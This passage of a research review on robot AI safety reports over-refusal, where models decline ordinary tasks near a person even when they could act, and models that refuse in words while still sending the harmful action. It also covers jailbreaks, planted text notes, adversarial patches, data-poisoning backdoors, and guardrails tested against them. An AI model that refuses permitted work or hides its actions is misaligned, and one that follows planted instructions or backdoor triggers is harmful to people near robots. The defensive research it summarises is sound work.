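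The researchers ran every simulated task three times with each model, first without a safeguard and then with one called LEASH. LEASH gives the model 13 written safety rules and uses a fast second model to check the task, each action and each release or pour. The table shows the share of simulated runs that a human reviewer judged harmful.

| Where the danger lies | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with safeguard | GPT-6 Luna | Luna with safeguard |
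|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | 11.5% | 0% | 82.8% | 20.7% |
| In the obvious way of doing it | 31.7% | 0% | 71.4% | 14.3% |
| In a sudden event | 2.2% | 0% | 77.8% | 17.8% |
| In an instruction planted in the scene | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In something the robot learned earlier | 0% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| All tasks | 11.2% | 0% | 61.2% | 12.7% |

Astra usually recognised harmful requests but often chose a dangerous route for harmless ones. With the safeguard, it took safer routes, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 79.0% to 80.8%. Much of the safeguard's effect seems to have come from the written rules, because the second model blocked only about half of the harmful requests and Astra refused the rest itself. Luna, a weaker model, caused some harm through clumsy movement, which rules about phones and water cannot fix.

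On the physical arm, Astra caused harm in two of 13 tasks without the safeguard and in none with it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also had no harmful runs with the safeguard, but Grok 4.7 still had five.

The figures are not injury rates, because every task contains a trap and "harm" includes near misses and damage, such as carrying milk over a power strip or hitting the table. The physical tests used silicone knives and a mannequin's hand. Where no harm was observed, the true rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 1% for the 276 simulated runs and 21% for the 13 runs on the physical arm.

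### Refusing, asking or acting

A robot could get a perfect harm rate by never moving. On the physical arm, the four better models came close to this whenever a person was involved. Zhu and colleagues asked them to move a cleaver past a person's hand and to put a small knife down beside a hand, and none of the four completed either task, with or without the safeguard. In simulation, Astra had safely completed 30 of 36 comparable runs without the safeguard.

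The models' stated reason for refusing was that the cameras were not accurate enough. But when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once. Refusing to swing a cleaver past someone's hand is defensible, but if the models also refuse every other task near a person, they cannot help anyone eat or get dressed.

In one memory task, the user tells the robot to put a sleeping pill in grandma's milk and says that she must never have more than one a night. Later the user asks for another. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused even the first pill every time, and did the same in four similar tasks with other medicines. Without the safeguard, these were the only memory tasks that Astra failed to complete. RoboRisk counts the refusals as incomplete, which assumes that the user may decide what goes into grandma's milk. But the instruction doesn't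 show that grandma agreed, so I would not call the refusal a clear mistake.

Asking is often better than either refusing or going ahead. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost of that harm, B the benefit if the action is harmless, and c the cost of interrupting somebody with a question. On average, acting is worth (1 − p)B − pH, refusing is worth nothing, and asking is worth (1 − p)B − c if the person knows the answer. The robot should therefore ask rather than act when

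pH > c

and ask rather than refuse when (1 − p)B > c.

Suppose a robot is unsure whether a bowl is safe to microwave. A warm lunch is worth 10 minutes of somebody's time, answering a question takes half a minute, and ruining the microwave is as bad as losing 500 minutes. If the chance that the bowl is unsafe is below 0.1%, the robot should microwave it without asking. It should refuse if the chance is above 95%, and ask if it is in between.

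The calculation leaves out several factors. The person may not know the answer, and people who are asked 30 questions a day may start saying yes without thinking. The owner also can't consent to a risk on a guest's behalf. Refusing can sometimes cause harm too, for example when someone having an asthma attack asks for an inhaler.

RoboRisk provides little evidence of how well models ask questions, because the researchers answered every question with the same reply, which gave permission to continue but added no information. A robot can sometimes find the answer without asking. When a robot can't see whether a lamp's cord is caught on something, Tsai and colleagues suggest that it either look from another angle or ask the user.

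A robot can also remain more useful by refusing only the harmful part of a request. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. One existing guardrail allowed the dangerous part, and another refused the whole request. The paper's planner splits a request into parts and drops the harmful ones. Working from a symbolic description of the surroundings, it completed the legitimate parts of 83.5% of 97 long instructions. It also checks the parts in combination, since actions such as pouring out bleach and pouring out ammonia can each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

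### From recognising a danger to avoiding it

A model that can explain a danger may still cause it when it controls a robot. Sinha and colleagues call this reasoning-action misalignment. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* by giving seven recent models the same five dangerous tasks in text, in simulation and on a physical two-armed robot. The tasks were to stab a baby doll, heat a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a lithium power bank in water, and pour ammonia and bleach into one cup.

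| What the model had to do | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user written instructions | 73% |
| Write a plan for a robot it supposedly controls | 84% |
| Write a program for a simulated robot, without images | 25% |
| Move a simulated gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Move a physical gripper, using camera images | 18% |

The physical trials covered six of the seven models. Three of them also controlled the robot's joints directly and refused more often, in 41% of trials.

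Part of the problem was perception, as when GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. But the models often failed even when they had the information they needed. Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials with the cleaning products and went ahead in 18 of those 21. In the 174 trials where a model agreed to put the can on the burner, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cited these dangers in text.

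This evidence is limited because each task had only one wording, another language model judged the simulated trials, and stabbing a doll hurts nobody. Some of the same models also did better in RoboRisk. Astra refused to put a power bank in water when it controlled RoboRisk's physical arm, while the six models in Sun and colleagues' gripper trials, including Astra, refused only 8 of 254 attempts with the power bank or the can. RoboRisk's instruction named the power bank, while Sun and colleagues called it a "black brick". This difference in wording can't be the whole explanation, because in simulation the models refused none of these trials even with a list of the objects. The control software may also matter, since RoboRisk's lets a model end a run with the status "refused", which could prompt it to refuse.

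Stronger models help, but better planning improves safety less than one might hope. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on written planning problems, with no robot or physics simulator. In one problem, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but counts as dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. Each problem defines its dangers as logical conditions, so a program can check every plan without relying on another model's assessment.

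Zhang and colleagues measured F, the share of problems for which a model finds a workable plan, and A, the share in which it avoids the danger whether or not the plan works. The share of plans that are both workable and safe is close to the product:

S ≈ F × A

Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised F by about 27 percentage points but A by only 4.5. The share of plans that are both workable and dangerous is roughly F × (1 − A), so it grows as planning improves. The smallest model produced almost no workable plans, and therefore almost no workable dangerous ones. One of the best open planners found a workable plan for 99.3% of the problems, and about 43% of all its plans were both workable and dangerous.

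Three commercial reasoning models did better, with A between 71% and 81%, so the open models' low scores are not a fixed limit. Even so, nearly one in five of the workable plans from GPT-5, the best of the three, was dangerous. Newer models may have improved further.

Written rules seem to help strong language models more than VLAs. Astra's harmful runs fell to zero with the safeguard, whereas telling a VLA to put safety first barely reduced its violations in SafeManip. However, the language models are slow, with Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol taking about four minutes per run in RoboRisk's simulations. A robot that has to react to a toddler needs a much faster model, but Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models were generally worse at judging danger.

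## Attacks through instructions

A robot may judge ordinary requests well and still do harm when someone words a request to defeat that judgement. A jailbreak is an instruction that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbroken chatbot usually produces text that a person still has to act on, but a jailbroken robot can act directly. A robot may also take instructions from people who would never get to use its owner's chatbot.

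### Who can give a robot instructions

The owner can talk to the robot all day and has the strongest claim to direct it, but might want to use it against a partner or grandparent. A visitor can reasonably ask the robot for a drink, but not for the contents of a desk drawer. Someone outside an open window has no right to ask for anything, but its microphones may pick up their voice. A person in another country can reach the robot through text written on a parcel.

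A maker could give each source of instructions a different level of authority. The robot might fetch drinks for anyone, unlock the door only for residents, and treat text as information but never as an order. This depends on recognising who is speaking, which is difficult in a noisy kitchen, and it would not stop a resident with bad intentions.

Researchers usually sort attackers by how much they know about the system. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B et al., 2026) describes three levels: a white-box attacker knows everything about the language model and the robot's software, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only give the robot input and watch what it does. Most visitors and passers-by have only black-box access.

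Speaking to a robot can be enough to attack it. In July 2024, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *BadRobot*, assumed an attacker who could only talk to the robot, as any user might, and knew nothing about the model inside. They got a real robot arm to attempt harmful acts. In October 2024, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, presented an automated attack called RoboPAIR and tested it at all three levels of access. The white-box target was an Nvidia driving model, tested on short video clips. The gray-box target was a wheeled robot called Jackal with GPT-4o as its planner, and the black-box target was Unitree's Go2, a commercial robot dog that takes voice commands and ran GPT-3.5. The attack often had a 100% success rate, although the robots refused the same requests when asked directly.

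Both papers showed that such attacks were possible, but they are poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a new home robot because their models are several generations old.

### Why a jailbreak has to produce a workable plan

Chatbot jailbreaks mostly failed when Zhang and colleagues tried them on robots. Some got the model to say harmful things, but the robot did not move. Robey and colleagues explain that a chatbot attack tends to produce information, such as a tutorial, whereas a robot needs commands. Even when the attack produces commands, they may call functions the robot does not have or direct it through a wall.

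An attack on a robot therefore has to get past several obstacles:

P(harm) = P(model agrees) × P(plan is workable, if it agrees) × P(harm, if the plan is workable)

If the three probabilities were 90%, 50% and 60%, the attack would cause harm 27% of the time. Only the first depends on whether the model refuses. The other two will probably rise as robots become more skilful.

The last probability also depends on the robot's surroundings. Huang and colleagues point out that a command to move forward may be safe in an open space but disastrous near a person. A filter that checks only the words of the command can't tell these cases apart.

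Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of steps rather than any single one, as with bleach and ammonia. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. For example, someone could ask a robot to put a stool under a window, and later ask it to open the window for some air. A filter that checks one step at a time would pass both, but together they give a toddler a way out. The two requests could also come from different people. A guardrail, meaning a separate check that can block or change a planner's instructions or plans, therefore has to consider the whole plan and what the robot did earlier.

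A safeguard also has to check the robot's plan, not its spoken reply. Zhang and colleagues found that a model could refuse an instruction in words and still send the requested action to the robot.

### Text in the robot's surroundings

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested whether printed notes could override a user's request. They photographed notes on a table in front of a robot arm and asked three models to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. An attack succeeded if the plan did what the note's writer wanted. The attack success rate was 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and a neutral note never had this effect. The study measured obedience to text rather than harm, since the arm did not move and a successful attack would typically have put a banana in the wrong basket.

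In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the text and given it priority over the user. Qwen's low attack success rate may be less reassuring, because its explanation did not mention the note in most of the attacks it resisted. It may have overlooked the text, and a more visible note might work better.

The researchers tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and almost to zero for Gemini and Qwen. Having the same model check the plan in a separate call cut the rate to 4.1% for GPT-4o, 2.9% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Covering all the text in the image before giving it to the model stopped every attack.

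But a robot that cannot read text cannot check a medicine label or a list of allergens, and it would miss real warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test in which a user told a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, near a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. With GPT-4o as its planner and no defence, the robot ignored the warning. In another test, words in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. The paper's defence handled both cases correctly, but two demonstrations are too few to show how reliable it is.

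One compromise would be to let text make the robot more cautious but never less. A sign could then stop the robot from touching a chair but could not authorise it to unlock a door. A prankster could still stop the housework, but that is usually a much smaller problem than an unlocked door.

Text can also affect robots that never received it. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated a team of kitchen robots in which a single call to a language model chose every robot's next action. Text given to one robot could change what its teammates did. Using a separate call for each robot reduced the problem but did not remove it. This could matter for services like Tau's, which sends two robots to most homes, if a shared planner ever replaces the robots' operators.

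Nagaraja and colleagues also counted attempted harmful actions separately from completed ones. If a robot tries to break a mug and misses, the attack on its planner has still worked, and a more skilful robot would have broken the mug.

Newer models may resist planted text much better, since neither GPT-6 model in RoboRisk caused any harm because of it.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

The best-known guardrail for robots is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Several of its designers had also worked on RoboPAIR. RoboGuard works in five steps.

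1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general rules and lists the robot's functions. The original rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places and objects, including which places connect.
3. A separate language model turns each rule into constraints for the current map. If there is broken glass in the hallway, for example, it might write □ ¬goto(hallway), meaning that the robot must never go to the hallway. This model does not see the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request cannot reach it directly.
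4. Ordinary software translates the robot's plan into a sequence of actions and checks it against all the constraints together, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ. The wording of the request has no influence on this check.
5. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that meets the constraints. In the published algorithm, this replaces the whole plan, including any harmless parts.

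RoboGuard can change its constraints during a task. In one test, the user told the robot to run into a person, but the robot's map showed nobody. RoboGuard let the robot explore, then added a constraint as soon as the robot found someone.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies φ, but not that φ is right. If the map leaves out the glass, or the language model writes the wrong constraint, RoboGuard will approve a dangerous plan. In later tests by Taheri and colleagues, every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because of a faulty constraint. In their example of the oven left on with its door open, the constraint prohibited switching the oven off.

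In the original simulation tests, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. An attacker who could see all of RoboGuard's internal decisions succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a physical Jackal, the success rate fell from 100% to zero across 35 harmful requests, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks. Because these samples are small, the 95% upper bounds are about 8% for the true attack success rate and 26% for the true false refusal rate.

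The Jackal could also do little except drive around, map places and inspect objects. A kitchen robot can pour, heat, cut and lock, so its guardrail has to generate correct constraints for many more kinds of action.

### Four tests of the same guardrail

Later tests by other researchers found a smaller benefit. The table shows how often RoboPAIR succeeded with and without RoboGuard.

| Test | What counts as success | No guardrail | RoboGuard |
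|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | The robot carries out an unsafe plan | 92% | 2% |
| Taheri and colleagues | The final plan contains the harm | 99% | 6% |
| RoboJailBench | The model accepts the request | 56% | 36% |
| Guardrail comparison, GPT-4o | The simulated home ends up in a harmful state | 50% | 29% |

The first two tests agree fairly well. They used the same 70 harmful requests, and with a sample that small, the difference between 2% and 6% could be chance. When Taheri and colleagues let the attacker see RoboGuard's decisions, the success rate rose to 10%.

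The third row comes from *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robot reasoning. The test paired each of 590 images with a harmful and a harmless instruction, and the model had to accept or refuse each instruction. The percentages in the table pool all the images. One of the BadRobot methods, which disguises a harmful request as an ordinary one, succeeded 75% of the time with or without RoboGuard, and 72% of the time with a safety prompt from Google.

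Part of the reason seems to be the translation in step 4. Yeke and colleagues noticed that it sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently", so a plan to pour boiling water near somebody looks like a plan to pour water. The researchers also had to supply the rules and maps for scenes that RoboGuard's designers had not prepared it for.

RoboGuard accepted all 590 harmless instructions, while the unguarded model accepted about 94%. The test involved no robot or movement, so an accepted instruction might still have led to a plan that failed.

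### Six guardrails compared

The broadest comparison so far dates from October 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, ran six guardrails in a household simulator, using 300 unsafe instructions, five attack methods and 300 safe instructions. They reported four main measures:

- The bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never steps in.
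- The hazard rate is the share of attacks that end with the harm done in the simulated home.
- The false refusal rate is the share of safe instructions that the guardrail blocks.
- The delay is the computing time that the guardrail itself adds to a safe task.

The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, except for the delay, which the researchers measured with GPT-4o. For the two guardrails with several versions, it shows the version that reads only the instruction.

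| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass | Hazard | False refusals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction, with a trained classifier | 40% | 18% | 3% | under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Instruction, with a trained classifier | 32% | 17% | 18% | under 1 s |
| MADRA | Instruction, through a debate between models | 48% | 25% | 6% | 9.7 s |
| RoboGuard | Whole plan | 93% | 24% | 3% | 7.6 s |
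| AgentSpec | Each action, with fixed rules | 80% | 32% | 4% | about 0 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with rules from a language model | 23% | 15% | 75% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but blocked three-quarters of the safe instructions. With GPT-4o as the planner, it cut the hazard rate from 48% to 6% and blocked 91% of safe instructions.

The bypass and hazard rates differ because an attack that gets past the guardrail can still fail. The planner may refuse or produce a plan that doesn't work, which is why only 42% of attacks caused harm even without a guardrail. A guardrail can also intervene without preventing harm if the planner responds with another dangerous plan.

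RoboGuard's figures are harder to explain. It intervened in only 7% of attacks, which should have lowered the hazard rate by at most seven percentage points, but the rate fell by 18. With GPT-4o, it intervened 18% of the time and the hazard rate fell by 24 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to RoboGuard's replanning, which can steer the robot away from harm even when RoboGuard misses the danger at first. If so, some of the runs they counted as bypasses probably included an intervention. The hazard rate is the better guide to safety here because it does not depend on what counts as an intervention.

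A low false refusal rate matters because almost all household requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. Llama Guard would wrongly block about 27 of the other 999 and have a 60% chance of catching the attack, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. A family would soon want a button to override the refusals, and an attacker could ask the robot's user to press it.

A 7.6-second delay is acceptable before the robot spends ten minutes on the dishes, but too long when a pan is about to boil over. Checking the instruction before planning is fastest, but checking each action gives the guardrail more information about what the robot is about to do.

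When Wang and colleagues also gave Llama Guard and EMBGuard the robot's camera image, both missed more attacks. EMBGuard's bypass rate doubled to 65%. The researchers suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes a request look more innocent. False refusals also fell, which fits that explanation. The result is discouraging because a guardrail needs information about the room to assess many of the dangers there.

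### What tests on known attacks can show

If a guardrail fails against a published attack, it needs more work. If it passes, the evidence is weaker, because attackers do not pick their methods at random. A benchmark usually reports the average success rate over the m attacks it includes:

average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)/m

Average success rates understate the risk from an attacker who knows which method works best. With RoboGuard in place, four attacks in RoboJailBench succeeded 35% of the time on average, but the best one succeeded 75% of the time. An unpublished method could succeed even more often.

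The same problem applies to perfect scores. Taheri and colleagues report that their own planner, RuleGraph, blocked all 70 of the original RoboGuard requests, even when the attacker could see its internal decisions. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 4%, but only for attacks of the same kind. In 5,400 trials by Samarakoon and colleagues, covering all text stopped every attack, but the trials reused the same 20 attack notes.

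None of the five attacks in the October comparison adapted to the defence, which would have been a harder test. The automated ones adjusted their wording against a planner, not the guardrail, so a determined attacker might do more damage than the table suggests. When attackers could see inside RoboGuard, success rates were 5% to 10%, but those attackers still used variants of RoboPAIR. Independent testers would provide better evidence if they were free to invent their own methods and the designers had not seen their attacks.

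Testers should also count attackers as well as attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

RoboGuard's best-informed attacker had a 5.2% success rate. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different. If the robot alerted the owner and stopped taking requests from a visitor after three blocked attempts, the calculated chance would fall to about 15%, but this would not help if the owner were the attacker.

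## Attacks through what the robot sees and through its training data

An attacker can also interfere with a robot without giving it any instruction. A printed pattern on the kitchen table can disrupt its movements even if it contains no words, and tampered training demonstrations can build in a fault that stays hidden until a particular object comes into view. A guardrail that checks requests and plans would probably miss both attacks, because the request is harmless, the plan is correct, and the failure is in the policy that carries out the plan.

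### Why a small change in the image can cause a large wrong movement

To a robot policy, a camera image is a long list of numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a common size for VLAs, contains 150,528 of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that the sideways speed of the robot's hand depends on each number through a small weight wᵢ. If n of the numbers change by amounts δᵢ, the speed changes by

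w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Random changes to n pixel values push the robot's hand left in some cases and right in others, so they mostly cancel out and their total effect grows only with √n. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the same way, so the total grows with n. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers about 5% of the image but contains 7,500 values. If all the weights are equally large, a pattern chosen by the attacker has about √7,500 ≈ 87 times the effect of a typical random one.

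Real networks are more complicated, but they also react far more strongly to chosen patterns than to random ones. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) put patches of this size into the simulated camera images of OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA failed 25% of its tasks with no patch, 47% with a random pattern and 100% with an optimised one.

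A patch also stays in view. A robot can normally correct a bad movement when it looks again, but the new image contains the same patch, which sends the arm off course again.

Many effective patches look a little like a robot arm. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) calls this a "phantom robot", meaning that the policy's visual features place the arm partly where the patch is. Xu and colleagues suspect that policies rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because it is in almost every training image. When Wang, Xu and Li added an ordinary-looking second arm to the scene, OpenVLA's success rate fell from between 53% and 78%, depending on the set of tasks, to 7% or less. A second arm could therefore cause failures even without an attacker, for example if two robots like Tau's cleaned the same kitchen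 autonomously.

### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Training makes the demonstrated action a as probable as possible, so −log π(a | I, q, ℓ; θ) measures how far the policy is from choosing it. The attacker looks for the permitted change δ that makes this error as large as possible on average:

max over δ ∈ Δ of E[ −log π(a | I ⊕ δ, q, ℓ; θ) ]

I ⊕ δ is the image with the change added, and E is the average over scenes and instructions. Δ is the set of permitted changes, such as all printable patterns that cover at most 5% of the image. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) looks for one patch that works across many scenes, regardless of its position or rotation. An attacker who wants a particular movement would instead maximize the probability of that movement.

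The defender chooses the policy's parameters θ to keep the worst case small:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of −log π(a | I ⊕ δ, q, ℓ; θ) ]

In this formula, the attacker can choose a new pattern for every image, which does at least as much damage as a single fixed patch. A policy that keeps this error low therefore also resists fixed patches.

Adversarial robustness always depends on Δ, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. A policy that withstands any pattern covering 5% of the image may fail when the pattern covers 10% or appears on a ball. No policy can withstand every possible change, because an attacker could put a cloth over the camera.

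### Printed patches

Much of this research began with *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), which the computer-vision conference ICCV published in October 2025. Wang, Han and colleagues attacked OpenVLA on LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks that LIBERO-Plus later extended. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks with no adversarial patch, 28.3% with random noise, and all of them with the strongest patches. These patches also worked on versions of OpenVLA trained for other tasks.

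On a physical UR10e arm, the attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The main text does not give the arm's failure rate on these tasks without the patch, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures the patch caused.

Later physical tests included that comparison. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team despite the surnames, mounted an 18 cm square printed patch facing the camera above an OpenVLA-controlled arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. The attacker could observe only the beginning of a task, a more realistic limit than in the ICCV study, but still needed some information from inside the model.

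Patches can also look like ordinary pictures. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) put one in front of a physical Franka arm that was moving a slice of bread to a basket. The arm froze while the patch was in view, continued when the researchers removed it and froze again when they put it back. Another patch made the arm move forward when it should not have. The paper gives no trial counts for the physical arm, so these demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often.

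In simulation, Han and colleagues made OpenVLA fail 100% of its tasks when they had full access to the model, and 86% when they could only submit images and see the resulting actions. The image-only method used about 200,000 queries per adversarial patch by default, though fewer would also have worked. A visitor could hardly run that many queries on a home robot, but an attacker with a copy of the model could run them on the copy.

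The 86% includes tasks that OpenVLA would have failed anyway. Han and colleagues also tested a patch that wasn't designed as an attack, and it raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. Some of the added failures in these studies may therefore come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

### A textured ball

A patch on a flat card looks different from every angle, and the robot may see it edge-on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, avoided this by putting a pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm, slightly smaller than a tennis ball. They tested it on 13 simulated tasks with two policies for two-armed robots, π0 and RDT, which has 1.2 billion parameters.

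The paper reports that the ball reduced average success rates by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, so the relative losses are larger. The table's averages are calculated from the individual task results because the paper's own averages are slightly off. The hard scenes have random lighting and irrelevant objects.

| Policy and scene | Success without the ball | Success with it | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
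|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| π0, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

On a physical two-armed robot, the ball reduced RDT's average success rate over five tasks from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's from 60.2% to 28.4%. (The paper also says that success rates "dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%". Those figures are the drop on the physical robot as a share of the drop in simulation.)

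Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain ball, so the pattern may not have caused the whole drop. It probably caused most of the drop for π0, because in Xu and colleagues' tests a random pattern raised π0's average failure rate by only about five percentage points. However, those tests used flat patches and different tasks.

The next table sorts these attacks by what the attacker needs, what the robot does and how well the attack worked outside simulation.

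| Attack | Access to the model | Main effect | Result on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the ICCV study | Full | Failed tasks, erratic movement | Worked in just over 43% of 100 trials |
| 18 cm print | Partial | Failed tasks | Average success fell from 65% to 10% |
| Natural-looking patch | Full, or actions only | Frozen arm or wrong movement | Demonstrated, with no trial counts |
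| Xu and colleagues' patch | Image-processing part only | Failed tasks | Simulation only |
| Textured ball | Outputs only | Failed tasks, movement off course | Average success fell by 26 to 32 points |

### Backdoors in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a policy learns from tampered demonstrations. The robot behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular mug on the worktop, and then makes the movement the attacker chose.

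*AttackVLA* (2025) describes the usual set-up. The attacker adds m tampered demonstrations to n clean ones, so the tampered share is

α = m/(n + m)

In the tampered demonstrations, the trigger is present and the attacker's movement replaces the correct one. Training fits the network to the clean and tampered demonstrations as closely as possible. This creates little conflict because the network can use the trigger to tell them apart. The paper's own backdoor activates only when a particular object is in view and the instruction contains a particular phrase. It was tested in simulation and on physical robots.

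An attacker may need to tamper with only a small share of a robot's training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 1% of the data tampered, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the attacker's movement in 86.4% of simulated runs with the trigger. Without the trigger, it still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks. However, the method also changes how the policy is trained, so the result is better evidence of what a dishonest model supplier could do than of what someone could achieve by adding a few bad demonstrations to a shared dataset.

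*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's starting position as the trigger, so inspecting the room would not reveal it. The paper reports an attack success rate above 90% across five VLAs and five real-world tasks.

Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor either. If the trigger appears by chance in one test in 10,000, a company that runs 500 tests has about a 5% chance of seeing it at all. Even then, the company might dismiss the result as a random fault.

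Shared data and open models matter because few robot makers collect all their own training data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot from 21 institutions. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 of them. If each lasted a minute, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to watch them all. A large company could afford to have a hundred people do it in a month, but watching may not be enough to catch an attack. One attack in the survey leaves the action labels correct and relies on tiny errors or pauses that look harmless alone but add up over a long task.

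A company that collects its own data is still exposed if it starts from a public model. Any backdoor in that model could survive further training. A patch developed on the public model can also work against a product built on it, even if the attacker never sees the company's parameters or data. In Wang, Xu and Li's tests, patches made for one set of tasks caused OpenVLA to fail almost every time on three other sets. Two of the three patches they tried on π0 carried over poorly, so a patch developed on a public model may not work on products built from it.

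Keeping models secret would make such attacks harder, but it would also keep out the independent researchers who find them. Li and colleagues note that most published attacks and defences use OpenVLA because anyone can download it.

### Defences and what they cost

**Adversarial training** finds damaging patches during training and tries to teach the policy to ignore them. Xu and colleagues applied this to the part of OpenVLA that processes images. The average failure rate under their own attack fell from 100% to 66%, while failures without a patch rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. Under the strongest attack from the ICCV study, the rate fell from 97% to 78%. The robot still fails most of its tasks under attack, including more than 90% of the longest ones. Training also takes longer because the developer has to keep generating new attacks.

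**Cleaning the image** takes fewer resources but does little. In the study that used the 18 cm print, patches made the policies fail 81.0% of simulated tasks on average. Compressing the images lowered the failure rate to 79.2%, and blurring them lowered it to 80.2%. The ICCV study tested four older defences, and its attack got past most of them. Stronger cleaning could also remove details the robot needs, such as the edge of a knife.

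**Checking the camera against the joint sensors** looks more promising. A robot can work out where its arm is from its joint sensors, and a patch cannot change their readings. Wang, Xu and Li calculate where the arm should appear in the image and compare this with where the policy's visual features place it. If the two disagree, the defence hides the suspicious part of the image from the policy. A physical robot arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. With so few trials, the true success rate with the defence could be from about 56% to 94%.

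In simulation, the defence barely affected performance when there was no attack. It also still worked when the attacker knew how it operated, since patches that avoided detection lost most of their effect. But the researchers tried only two such attacks, on one model. The defence also cannot catch a pattern that changes how an object looks to the policy but does not affect the arm. For example, a patch that made a bottle of bleach look like washing-up liquid could go undetected.

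**Several cameras** help if the attacker can reach only some of them. When only one camera could see the textured ball, success fell by 14 to 19 points, about half as much as when all three could. Xu and colleagues also found that OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which have a second camera on the wrist, resisted patches better than OpenVLA, which has one camera. Patches still raised the average failure rate from 3% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 15% to 46% for π0. OpenVLA-OFT rarely fails on these tasks without a patch, so ordinary reliability is not enough to protect a policy.

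**A certified bound** is a proof that no change in Δ can move the robot's action by more than a stated amount r:

‖action(I ⊕ δ) − action(I)‖ ≤ r for every δ ∈ Δ

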